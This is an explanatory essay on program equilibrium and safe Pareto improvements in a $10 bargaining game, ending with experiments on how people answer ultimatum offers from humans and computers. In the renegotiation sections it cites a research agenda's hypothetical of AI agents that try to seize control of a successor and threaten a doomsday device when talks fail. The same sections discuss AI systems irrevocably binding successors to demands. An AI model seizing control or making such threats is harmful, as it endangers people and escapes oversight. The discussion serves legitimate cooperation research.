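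With a cap of $9, the minimax payoff rises to $1. All 45 pairs still pass, including $1 each, though a player who deviates from the $1 pair no longer loses anything. But the cap rules out equilibria in which either player averages less than $1.

Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but each does so separately. If two players want to average $4.50 and $5.50 without wasting anything, their demands must add up to $10 every time. Separate randomisation can't guarantee that, and fixed demands can't give those averages because demands must be in whole dollars. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, solve this with a lottery that both players control. Each player submits a plan, a fallback demand and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the lottery adds the two numbers and drops the whole part. A result below one half could mean $4 and $6, and anything else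 $5 each. As long as one player picks her number at random, every result is equally likely, so the other can't bias it. If the plans differ, each player makes her fallback demand of $10.

The lottery lets players reach any individually rational average of feasible outcomes. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, it raises the best equal payoff from 3⅛ to 5 points each. The lottery works only because their rules exclude devices that respond to the number inside the other player's device.

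### Exploitation with readable code

Suppose she submits a program that always demands $9, and he submits one that works out what the other program will demand and takes the rest. She gets $9 and he gets $1. The pair is a program equilibrium because neither player would earn more by submitting a different program. Her program leaves him only $1, and his never demands less than $1.

His program doesn't need to read hers. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if a pair of fixed actions is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, programs that always take those actions are a program equilibrium. All nine full splits are therefore program equilibria, including the most lopsided ones. Readable code adds other equilibria but doesn't remove these.

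Two programs that always demand $5 are also in equilibrium, so the players can split $10 evenly without a copy-checker or any other program that reads code. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, constant programs can't sustain cooperation, because each player would gain by switching to constant defection.

### A program that yields cannot support an even split

If a program demands $1 whenever it faces a program that always demands $9, the player who submits it gets $1 in any program equilibrium. The other player could earn $9 by submitting the program that always demands $9, so in equilibrium she must earn at least that much. She can't earn more than $9, so she earns exactly $9.

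This applies to the yielder, the agent that takes the remaining $1 against the $9 rock and splits evenly with its own copies. Two yielders get $5 each, but either player would gain $4 by replacing her yielder with a $9 rock. This is true however sensibly the yielder plays against other programs.

A program may still yield some of the time. If it yields to a constant demand of d dollars with probability y, that demand earns d × y dollars on average. In an equilibrium that gives the other player v dollars, d × y can't exceed v.

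| Constant demand | Highest chance of yielding if the other side gets $5 | If the other side gets $7 |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | 100% |
| $7 | 71% | 100% |
| $8 | 63% | 88% |
| $9 | 56% | 78% |

The middle column shows Yudkowsky's lottery again, this time as a limit on every program in an even-split equilibrium. Such a program can earn at most 56 cents on average against a $9 rock. A copy-checker earns nothing against the rock, but a player could add a line that makes it yield to constant demands of $9 with probability 5/9, and two of these modified programs would still be in equilibrium.

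King's selective agent avoids the limit by yielding only to natural rocks, which a program that receives nothing but code can't do.

The argument also needs the constant $9 program to be available. Duclaux and colleagues assume that players can always submit constant programs. Kalai and colleagues instead require that each player can decline to commit and just play the game. The other player's device can then detect that he hasn't committed, but not what he is about to demand, so it must respond the same way to an uncommitted demand of $9 as to one of $5.

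### Cooperating without identical code

Copy-checkers are fragile because they defect against any program written differently, even another copy-checker. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard wrote his program in BASIC while McAfee specified his as a formula in recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

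FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, doesn't have this problem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. It credits Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. These results concern the prisoner's dilemma, and the $10 programs below adapt them as illustrations.

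A prover is a program that demands $5 when it can prove that the other program demands at most $5 against it, and $10 otherwise. It looks for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs.

When two provers meet, each one's demand depends on what it can prove about the other's. Both demanding $5 and both demanding $10 seem equally consistent, and Löb's theorem settles which happens. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a sound system proves only true statements but generally can't prove that about itself.

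Let the provers be F and G. Write A for "F demands $5 against G" and B for "G demands $5 against F". A prover only ever demands $5 or $10, so proving that G demands at most $5 is the same as proving B. The system can then reason as follows:

1. If there is a proof of B, F finds it and demands $5, so A is true.
2. If there is a proof of A, G finds it and demands $5, so B is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each.
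4. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then A and B are both true.

Line 4 is the premise Löb's theorem requires, so the system proves "A and B". Both searches then succeed, and both provers demand $5. The argument does not require F and G to be alike in any other respect.

Two provers are also in equilibrium, because a prover never demands less than $5 and so nobody can get more than $5 from it.

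The result depends on the provers acting on finding a proof rather than on failing to find one. A more trusting program might demand $5 unless it can prove that the other demands more than $5, in which case it demands $10. The four lines above still hold with "demands $10" in place of "demands $5", so two trusting programs each prove that the other will demand $10. Both then demand $10 and get nothing. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study both kinds of program in the prisoner's dilemma and warn that designs that seem cooperative can defect against each other.

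Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch and colleagues give theirs a limit of k characters and have them try every string in alphabetical order. Ten characters are too few to prove even that a constant defector defects, but a billion, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

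### Provers and fixed demands

Against the $9 rock, a prover looks for a proof that the rock demands at most $5. It finds none, because the rock demands $9 and the proof system is sound. The prover then demands $10, and both get nothing. It forgoes the remaining $1 every time, which is more often than an even-split equilibrium requires.

Against a program that always demands $1, the proof is easy to find and the prover demands $5, leaving $4 unclaimed. FairBot has a similar weakness, since it cooperates with a program that would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues see no reason to cooperate with such a program. They compare doing so to a person with a cold infecting his friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse.

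Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. A prudent prover for the $10 game could demand $5 if it can prove that the other program demands at most $5 against it and more than $1 against a program that always demands $9. Otherwise, it would demand $9.

Proving that a prudent prover refuses the constant $9 program, or rock, requires showing that the prover finds no proof that the rock is moderate. This depends on assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger system for this proof, Peano arithmetic with that assumption added as an axiom. Two prudent provers can then each prove that the other refuses the rock, and Löb's theorem lets them prove that they are moderate toward each other.

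| | Against its own copy | Against constant $9 | Against constant $5 | Against constant $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant $5 | $5 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| Copy-checker | $5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Prover | $5 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| Prudent prover | $5 | $0 | $5 | $9 |
| Yielder | $5 | $1 | $5 | $9 |

The prover earns no more here than a one-line program that returns 5. Its proof search matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where a constant program can't secure cooperation, but in the $10 game only the prudent version gains from it. The yielder does at least as well as the others in every column, yet it is the only program in the table that can't be part of an equilibrium with an even split. It also does badly against a prudent prover, which proves that the yielder gives in to the rock and then demands $9.

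### Programs that run each other

A player could skip the proofs and have her program run the other one to see what it demands. Her program would then demand $5 if the other demands at most $5, and $10 otherwise. But two such programs would run each other forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program sometimes act without running the other program. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. He likens this to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

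In the $10 game, a program of this kind demands $5 outright with probability ε and otherwise runs the other program first. When two of them play each other, each run starts another until one program demands $5 outright. The program that ran it demands $5 in response, and so on back up the chain, so both players always get $5. If ε is 5%, each player's program sets off 19 further runs on average, and more than 100 about once in 180 games.

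Cooperating without looking at the other program is risky in the prisoner's dilemma, because a constant defector gains each time. In Yudkowsky's 2013 example, the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector. Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking with probability ε, so a constant defector averages 2 + 3ε against it. To keep that average from exceeding the 3 from mutual cooperation, ε must be at most one third. Splitting $10 evenly carries no such risk, because an opponent that demands $9 still gets nothing when the program demands $5 without looking.

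Programs that run each other can also split the money evenly with programs that look for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines this question for the prisoner's dilemma. In the $10 game, suppose a prover demands $5 if it finds a proof that the other program will demand $5, and the other program runs the prover and demands $5 if the prover does. If there is a proof that the other program demands $5, the prover finds it and demands $5, so the other program does too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and each program gets $5.

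### What a single run can miss

Simulation has more trouble with the wasteful outcomes that the folk theorem allows. Suppose each player's program is meant to demand $1. With probability 5% it demands $1 without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and demands $1 if that run returns $1, and $10 if it returns anything else. A program that always demands $9 earns only 45 cents on average against this one, less than the $1 it would get by demanding $1.

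But a player could submit a program that tosses a coin to choose between demanding $1 and $9. The toss in the simulation is independent of the toss in the real game. The simulation shows $1 half the time, so the other program demands $1 in 52.5% of games, including the 5% in which it demands blindly. The coin-tosser's demand averages $5, so it earns $2.63 on average, and the arrangement breaks down.

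A program could remove the gain from any such mixture by running the coin-tosser nine times and demanding $1 only if every run returns $1. But if both programs did this, each run would start an average of 8.55 new runs, and the programs would probably never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a similar "hydra of simulations" in three-player games, where each program has to run two others.

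Their solution gives all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the start, so each simulated program has fewer numbers left before the first one below ε. The sequence therefore limits the depth of nested simulations, however many programs each one runs. A simulated program has no way to detect that it is in a simulation, just as players in a repeated game that may stop after any round don't know which round is the last.

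Shared random numbers also deal with the coin-tosser. If a simulated program consults private random numbers, the program running it gets a special symbol instead of a demand, and can respond by demanding $10. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above the minimax level. The result covers $1 each when players can demand $10, but not when demands are capped at $9, because the minimax payoff is then also $1.

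"Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria" shows that its programs still reach more outcomes than Oesterheld's without shared random numbers. It also proves that, without those numbers, no simulation-based programs can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Cost, access and choice

Oesterheld argues that running an opponent takes less computation than proving things about it. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can save work by first trying to prove the statements most likely to cut short a loop of mutual reasoning. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, while anyone with the network can run it. Simulation is slow when ε is small, and two provers will demand $10 from each other if the limit on proof length is too low.

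All these programs also need their opponent's true code. If she shows him one program and runs another, his proof is about the wrong program. LaVictoire and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and do not think their theorems apply directly to people, or in any straightforward way to governments and companies. Duclaux and colleagues have checked results about provers in the proof assistant Lean, and have begun to study programs that get only partial information about each other.

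King's result that no agent does best against every opponent also holds for these programs. Barasz and colleagues show this for the prisoner's dilemma, using an opponent that cooperates with every program except one. More generally, a program that reads another's code can penalise any feature of that code, including one that has no effect on what the other program does.

The players' harder problem is choosing among so many equilibria. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria "require a high degree of coordination". They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If the two can talk first, they will probably sign the same contract, even if nothing they say is binding.

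Replacing copy-checkers with provers does not settle which split to choose. Barasz and colleagues note that the equivalents of FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining games without resolving them, and the $10 game was already a bargaining game. One prover might demand $7 if it can prove that the other program demands at most $3. It will reach a deal with a prover that demands $3 if it can prove that the other demands at most $7. If it meets a prover written for an even split, neither finds the proof it needs, and both demand $10.

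## Two programs locked into demands that do not fit together

Programs that can read each other's code can still clash, as two provers written for different splits do, because reading the code doesn't correct a player's mistake about which program the other player would send.

### The Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates such mistakes with the Scheduling Game. Two people each have an AI assistant arrange a meeting between them, and they meet only if both assistants choose the same one of three time slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they don't meet, both get nothing.

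The assistants are programs that read each other's code. Suppose his program picks slot 2 unless her code is "always slot 1", in which case it picks slot 1. Her best choice is then "always slot 1", which earns her 3. But if he has sent "always slot 2", that choice earns her nothing. She could be sure of 1 by sending "always slot 2" herself, so she prefers "always slot 1" if she thinks the chance that his program will switch to slot 1 is above one third. If he reasons the same way about her program, he sends "always slot 2" while she sends "always slot 1", and they never meet.

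Each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs. Game theorists call such a combination of programs and beliefs a subjective equilibrium. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, it allows an owner to be wrong about what the other player submits. The folk theorem describes what programs can achieve in Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that these programs will avoid incompatible demands.

### Two programs that always demand nine

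The same thing can happen in the $10 game. One program, which we can call the bluffer, demands $1 if the other program's code is "always $9" and demands $9 otherwise. It is designed to exploit any opponent that might yield, while avoiding a clash with one that can't.

Against a bluffer, "always $9" earns $9, and any other program earns at most $1. No program earns more than $1 against "always $9". A player who is sure that her opponent has sent one of these two programs should therefore send "always $9" if she thinks the chance of a bluffer is above one in nine. If both players hold these beliefs, both send "always $9" and get nothing.

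She needs to be more confident that her opponent is bluffing if she might also meet fair opponents. Suppose half of all opponents split evenly with a reasonable program and give nothing to "always $9". If she demanded $5 from them and $1 from everyone else, she would average $3, so "always $9" is better only if more than a third of all opponents are bluffers.

### Safe Pareto improvements

One response is to leave the players' beliefs and demands as they are and make the clash less harmful. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to all players' strategies that leaves none worse off, whatever the original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who send representatives to play for them and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play.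 In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would have fought over a territory tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

The idea grew out of surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed these in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year. An agent with a surrogate goal also cares about something it would not otherwise mind losing, so that people who want to threaten it will target that instead of its original goals. If the agent gives in as often as before, the threateners lose nothing, and any threat they carry out does less harm.

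In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, players agree to give their representatives different preferences, which is hard for outsiders to check. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for SPIs based on promises that anyone can verify by watching the game. In one method, called a token game, the players agree which real outcome each pair of moves will produce, then write their moves on pieces of paper and turn them over together. If the token game has the same strategic structure as the original game, the players should play it the same way. If each of its outcomes is also at least as good for both players as the corresponding original outcome, neither can lose by agreeing to it.

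This method fails in the $10 game. To preserve the structure, a player's payoff v must become mv + b, where m is positive and m and b are the same for every outcome. A split of $9 and $1 already uses all the money, so neither player's payoff can rise without the other's falling, and both must stay the same. The same applies to the reverse split, so for each player $9 must remain $9 and $1 must remain $1. This is possible only if m = 1 and b = 0, so a clash still gives both players nothing.

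Letting the players pay each other or destroy money doesn't help, because the same argument applies. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found that selling the waste to an outsider would work. The players promise to always collect the full $10, pay themselves what their token demands would have earned, and give the rest to whoever holds a certificate. They sell the certificate before they play and share the price equally.

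Suppose both players mix between $9 and $1 in the equilibrium described earlier, where each averages $1. The certificate then pays $10 when both demand $9 (probability 64/81) and $8 when both demand $1 (probability 1/81), so it is worth $8 on average. If the buyer pays $8, each player receives $4 from the sale and an average of $1 from the game, for an average total of $5. The buyer must have no influence on play, and the players must make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by promising to clash more often.

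*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. If they can agree in advance on what to do for each pair of defaults, an SPI exists whenever one of the possible default outcomes is wasteful. Programs that read each other are well suited to this, because each can work out what the other would have demanded.

### How a renegotiation program works

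DiGiovanni and colleagues build SPIs from renegotiation programs. Each contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would otherwise have sent, and a rule that assigns to every outcome either the same outcome or one that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. It runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default against that program and stops.
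2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would demand from each other.
3. It looks up the outcome that its own rule assigns to that result, and the outcome that the other program's rule assigns.
4. If the two rules give the same outcome, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise, it makes its default demand.

Suppose she takes "always $9" as her default and adds a rule that turns two demands of $9 into $5 each. The table shows what she earns with and without the rule.

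| Opponent | "Always $9" | "Always $9" with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiates two nines to $5 each | $0 | $5 |
| Renegotiates two nines to $6 for itself and $4 for her | $0 | $0 |
| Always demands $9 | $0 | $0 |
| Always demands $1 | $9 | $9 |
| Bluffer that yields only to the exact code "always $9" | $9 | $0 |
| Bluffer that also yields if her default is "always $9" | $9 | $9 |

She gains $5 against a program with the same rule but loses $9 against the bluffer that checks for exact code. Her program no longer matches "always $9", so the bluffer demands $9.

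DiGiovanni and colleagues rule out this loss by assuming that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. This means that if two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, each treats the other as it would have treated the other's default. Adding a renegotiation rule then never leaves a player worse off, whatever her default. If players also prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff, there is a subjective equilibrium in which everyone renegotiates.

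Taken literally, the yielding program in the Scheduling Game breaks this assumption, since it too looks for exact code. Its author could easily have it also inspect the default inside a renegotiation program, but she might have a reason not to. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out in its research agenda on SPIs that agents may fear that reacting to fine details of another program will let others exploit them. They might instead respond only to a rough fact, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against those that do.

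Renegotiation can improve the outcome without settling the dispute. In one of the agenda's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor, and each will try to seize control if the talks fail. One demands half of the influence over those values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, and if these clash they still fight for control, but without the device.

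### The least that renegotiation guarantees

The renegotiators in the table's second row fail because one proposes replacing the clash with an even split and the other demands $6. The players must still bargain, now over how to avoid losing the $10. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing side payments made SPIs more common but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one.

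DiGiovanni and colleagues give a partial solution. Each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the clash. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players must use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because they can adjust their sets to get the same results under any other rule.

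Suppose two players have each demanded $9 of the $10, so their demands clash. Each can offer every outcome in which the other player gets exactly $1 and the one making the offer gets anything from $1 to $9. The only outcome in both sets is $1 each, so each player gets a dollar instead of nothing, and $8 goes unclaimed. They may do better if either has offered more.

She risks little by making this offer. It gives him no more than he could get by accepting her demand for $9, so it gives him no reason to hold out. If she also offered $5 each, he might refuse the $1 he would otherwise have accepted.

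In other games, the same construction guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff they could receive in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these guaranteed payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, following work by Matthew Rabin. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and the lowest payoff in either is 1, so both players get at least as much as slot 3 would give them.

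The guarantee depends on further assumptions. Players must be certain that nobody punishes this kind of renegotiation either. They must also be certain that if they add only these minimal offers, the other program will either keep its offers unchanged or add some from the same list. Finally, a player who expects to earn the same with or without the extra offers must prefer to make them. Under these assumptions, for every subjective equilibrium that gives someone less than the minimum, there is another in which the players add these offers and everyone gets at least the minimum.

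In the whole-dollar game, the efficient outcomes are the nine splits that add up to $10, and the least anyone gets in them is $1. The theorem assumes a continuous range of actions only to ensure that suitable offers always exist, and in this game they exist even with whole dollars.

The guarantee is therefore worth exactly $1, and only because demands must be in whole dollars. If players could demand any whole number of cents, an efficient split could leave one of them with a single cent, so the guarantee would be worth one cent. If they could demand any positive fraction, there would be no smallest share, and the guarantee would be worth nothing. Each player could follow the scheme and still offer the other next to nothing after a clash.

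The guarantee is worth much more when a clash is far worse than giving in. In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 points in a crash, while the worst efficient outcome for a driver is losing 1 point by swerving when the other goes straight. If both drivers have committed to going straight, renegotiation would therefore save each of them at least 99 points. In the $10 game, a player who yields completely gets only $1 more than one who clashes.

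### Renegotiating again and again

Since $1 each leaves $8 unclaimed, the players might try renegotiating from there. Suppose their programs do this over many rounds, and each round starts from the previous result and must improve on it. One might expect them to end up using nearly the whole $10.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that it need not. Suppose one player believes that the other will offer more in every round and will probably end up accepting an outcome almost as good for her as getting $9. She then wants to concede as little as possible before then, so that she can still get that outcome. If the other player believes the same about her, both make tiny concessions and neither makes the large offer the other expects.

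For example, suppose the players use lotteries to reach average payoffs between whole dollars. If their payoffs start at $1 each and rise by a cent every round, they will each have $1.10 after ten rounds, with $7.80 unclaimed. The proof shows that for any number of rounds and any margin above the minimum, however small, some beliefs consistent with the earlier assumptions leave both players within that margin. Players with other beliefs may do far better, but repetition alone doesn't raise the guaranteed payoff.

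### Whether a cushion encourages higher demands

If a clash costs less, players have less reason to avoid one. Suppose a player can either split the money evenly, for $5 each, or demand $9, and thinks her opponent will yield with probability y. If he doesn't yield, renegotiation gives her c dollars. Demanding $9 is worth 9y + c(1 − y) dollars on average, which exceeds $5 when y is above (5 − c)/(9 − c).

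| Payoff to her after a clash | Chance of yielding above which she demands $9 |
|---|---|
| $0 | 56% |
| $1 | 50% |
| $3 | 33% |
| $5 | 0% |

Yudkowsky's lottery, in which a player yields to a $9 demand just under 5/9 of the time, deters that demand only if refusal leaves the other player with nothing. A guaranteed dollar changes this only slightly. If refusal leaves her with $1, he has to yield less than half the time, and he loses about 6 cents on average against each natural rock. A rule that turned every clash into an even split would defeat the lottery, because demanding $9 would be worthwhile if there were any chance that he would yield.

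The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It considers two precise versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

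An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose she expects most opponents to renegotiate, so she makes "always $9" her default. Her default is the same whoever she meets, so she satisfies participation independence. She then meets a program that always demands $5 and doesn't renegotiate, and they both get nothing. She fails the second condition because she would have demanded $5 if she had known that this opponent would not renegotiate.

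In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, players choose their programs independently, so participation independence holds automatically. The agenda leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary. It also acknowledges a flaw in the published renegotiation program. The program makes its minimal offer to anyone willing to renegotiate in this way, however aggressively, so an opponent risks little by pushing for more. Withholding the offer from such opponents looks like an easy fix, but according to the agenda, this still needs to be confirmed formally.

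Oesterheld points out a separate gap in the argument for SPIs, which is that a new strategy can beat a particular default without beating every alternative. Two players who would otherwise send "always $9" are better off adding a renegotiation rule, but one of them might do better still by dropping the $9 demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by allowing any program as the default. A player who would rather demand $5 can add the rule to a program that does so, and under their assumptions she loses nothing by adding it.

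### Rocks and early commitments

A $9 rock cannot renegotiate because it has no second demand. A renegotiation program that meets one runs its default, and earns $1 if the default yields and nothing if it doesn't. Renegotiation also doesn't help two rocks that meet each other.

If nobody punishes renegotiation, an author who wants the money can add it to her $9 program and still win as much from players who yield. She has a reason to leave it out only if she thinks a program without it will frighten more players into yielding, or if she must commit before she has heard of renegotiation.

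That last possibility is the main concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center published the agenda in April 2026, after a February workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that earlier systems or the people overseeing them might rule them out by accident. If a system irrevocably binds its successor to a demand without providing for renegotiation, the successor can't add that provision later.

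A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. The agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

An agent may also need to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment. If it already cares about the surrogate, it loses something when a threat against the surrogate is carried out, so it has reason to keep its demands moderate. If it fixes its demands first, it can set them high, knowing that future threats will target something it doesn't yet care about.

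The agenda proposes testing whether current language models recommend irreversible commitments without considering SPIs, including when a user asks for such a commitment, and whether they make clear mistakes about SPIs after receiving an explanation. It links to a preliminary example of such a test, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists a piece by DiGiovanni called *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* among its research. In the agenda, DiGiovanni reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a good deal of background material, but that they help with some conceptual tasks. He expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

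## People who play against computers

Neither CDT nor LDT gives a player a reason to refuse $1 from a $9 rock. People do refuse small offers from each other, and researchers have tested whether they still refuse when a computer or a chance device makes the offer.

### What people accept from each other

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, had 21 pairs of inexperienced players divide 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of the 21 offered half. With experienced players a week later, the average offer was 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. Offers fell slightly with experience but remained far above the minimum that subgame perfection predicts. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum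 game* reports that in the many experiments since then, most proposers offer 40–50% and responders tend to refuse offers below 30%.

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey and colleagues, 2003), each of 19 participants met ten people and then, in a brain scanner, answered one offer from each of them to split $10. The participants accepted every even split and the vast majority of $3 offers, but refused about half of the $2 offers and about 60% of the $1 offers.

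At those rates, a proposer averages about $4 by offering $2 and $3.60 by offering $1, so both offers earn her less than an even split. Yudkowsky's lottery would also make both offers worse than an even split, but it would refuse fewer of them, about 38% at $2 and 44% at $1. An offer of $3 earns her more than an even split if responders accept it more than 71% of the time, as these participants apparently did. A responder who wanted to deter every unequal offer would have to refuse $3 more often than they did, but could refuse $1 less often.

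### Offers that no person chose

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared offers from a person who would keep the rest, a disinterested party, and a computer that chose at random. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when they came from the computer. They may have done so because they had nobody to blame, or because they considered a random draw fair when either player could have received the larger share. A $9 rock gives its opponent no chance of the larger share, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat one.

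Sanfey and colleagues also gave their participants ten offers from a computer, identical to the ten from people. Participants refused offers of $2 and $1 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. The anterior insula, a brain region active in pain, anger and disgust, also responded more strongly to unfair offers from people, and participants with stronger responses refused more of these offers. The researchers had fixed all the offers in advance, including those that seemed to come from people. They say no participant reported being suspicious.

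*Money talks* (2014) found a larger gap with 28 participants, who refused 34% of offers from people and 18% of offers from computers. These figures combine even splits with unfair offers of 20%. Participants refused only 5% of even splits overall, so they must have refused 58% to 68% of the unfair offers from people and 26% to 36% of those from computers.

People are much more willing to accept a small amount from a machine than from a person, but in this experiment they still rejected at least a quarter of the machine's low offers. An LDT agent would reject such an offer only if it thought somebody had programmed the computer in the hope that the agent would accept. The researchers did program the computer, but they don't profit if a participant accepts $2.

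### What the proposer could have offered instead

A person can also be unable to make a better offer. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), how often responders refused an offer of $2 out of $10 depended on what else the proposer could have offered. This would not happen if people cared only about the final division.

*There's Something about a Fair Split* (2012) repeated the comparison with 50 participants. In some rounds the proposer chose between the available offers, and in others a computer chose for the proposer. The table shows how often participants refused an 8:2 split, averaged over both kinds of round.

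| What the proposer could have offered instead | 8:2 offers refused |
|---|---|
| An even split | 47.3% |
| A split that favoured the responder | 39.3% |
| Nothing else | 22.3% |
| A split even worse for the responder | 18.6% |

People were about twice as likely to refuse the offer when the proposer had passed over an even split as when she had no alternative. This is roughly how an LDT responder would behave. If the proposer could make only one offer, she can't have chosen it because she expected the responder to accept, so he should take the $2.

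The comparison between people and computers fits less well. Participants refused 33.2% of the offers that proposers chose and 30.5% of those the computer chose. The difference depended on which other offer was available. If it came entirely from the rounds in which an even split was available, participants would have refused about 53% of the proposers' 8:2 offers in those rounds and 42% of the computer's. Even 42% is almost double the rate when there was no alternative. People apparently resent missing out on an even split, whether or not the proposer is responsible.

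*Ultimatum game: regret or fairness?* (2023) proposes that responders are more likely to refuse when their regret at refusing would be smaller than the proposer's regret at not having offered more. Suppose a responder refuses $2 from a proposer who could have offered $5. He has lost $2, but she has lost the $5 she would have kept from an even split. If her alternative was to offer $8, she has lost only the $2 she would have kept, so their regrets are equal. If she had no alternative, she has nothing to regret. This explanation gives the same order as the first three rows of the table without assuming that responders want to punish bad intentions. But a computer that chooses for itself presumably feels no regret, so on this account people should almost never refuse its offers.

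### Studies that find no difference

In other experiments, people treated humans and computers alike. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013) added a third player who receives a share but cannot accept or refuse the offer. Responders accepted 52% of offers from people and 53% from computers. When an offer was unfair to both the responder and the third player, the typical responder refused it almost every time, whether it came from a person or a computer.

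*Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) tested algorithms that imitated people, maximised their own gains, or came without an explanation. Participants generally treated all of them much as they treated human opponents.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points with each other or with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. A player who refused the opening offer could make a counteroffer, and the first player could then make a final offer. Points lost value with delay, so at the second stage the first player's points kept 60% of their value and the second player's kept 40%. Responders accepted 85.3% of opening offers below 50 points from people and 86.0% of those from the AI.

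| Study | Offers included | Refused from a person | Refused from a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Money talks* | Even splits and offers of 20% | 34% | 18% |
| *There's Something about a Fair Split* | 8:2 splits | 33.2% | 30.5% |
| *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* | Fair and unfair splits | 48% | 47% |
| Fu and colleagues | Opening offers below half | 14.7% | 14.0% |

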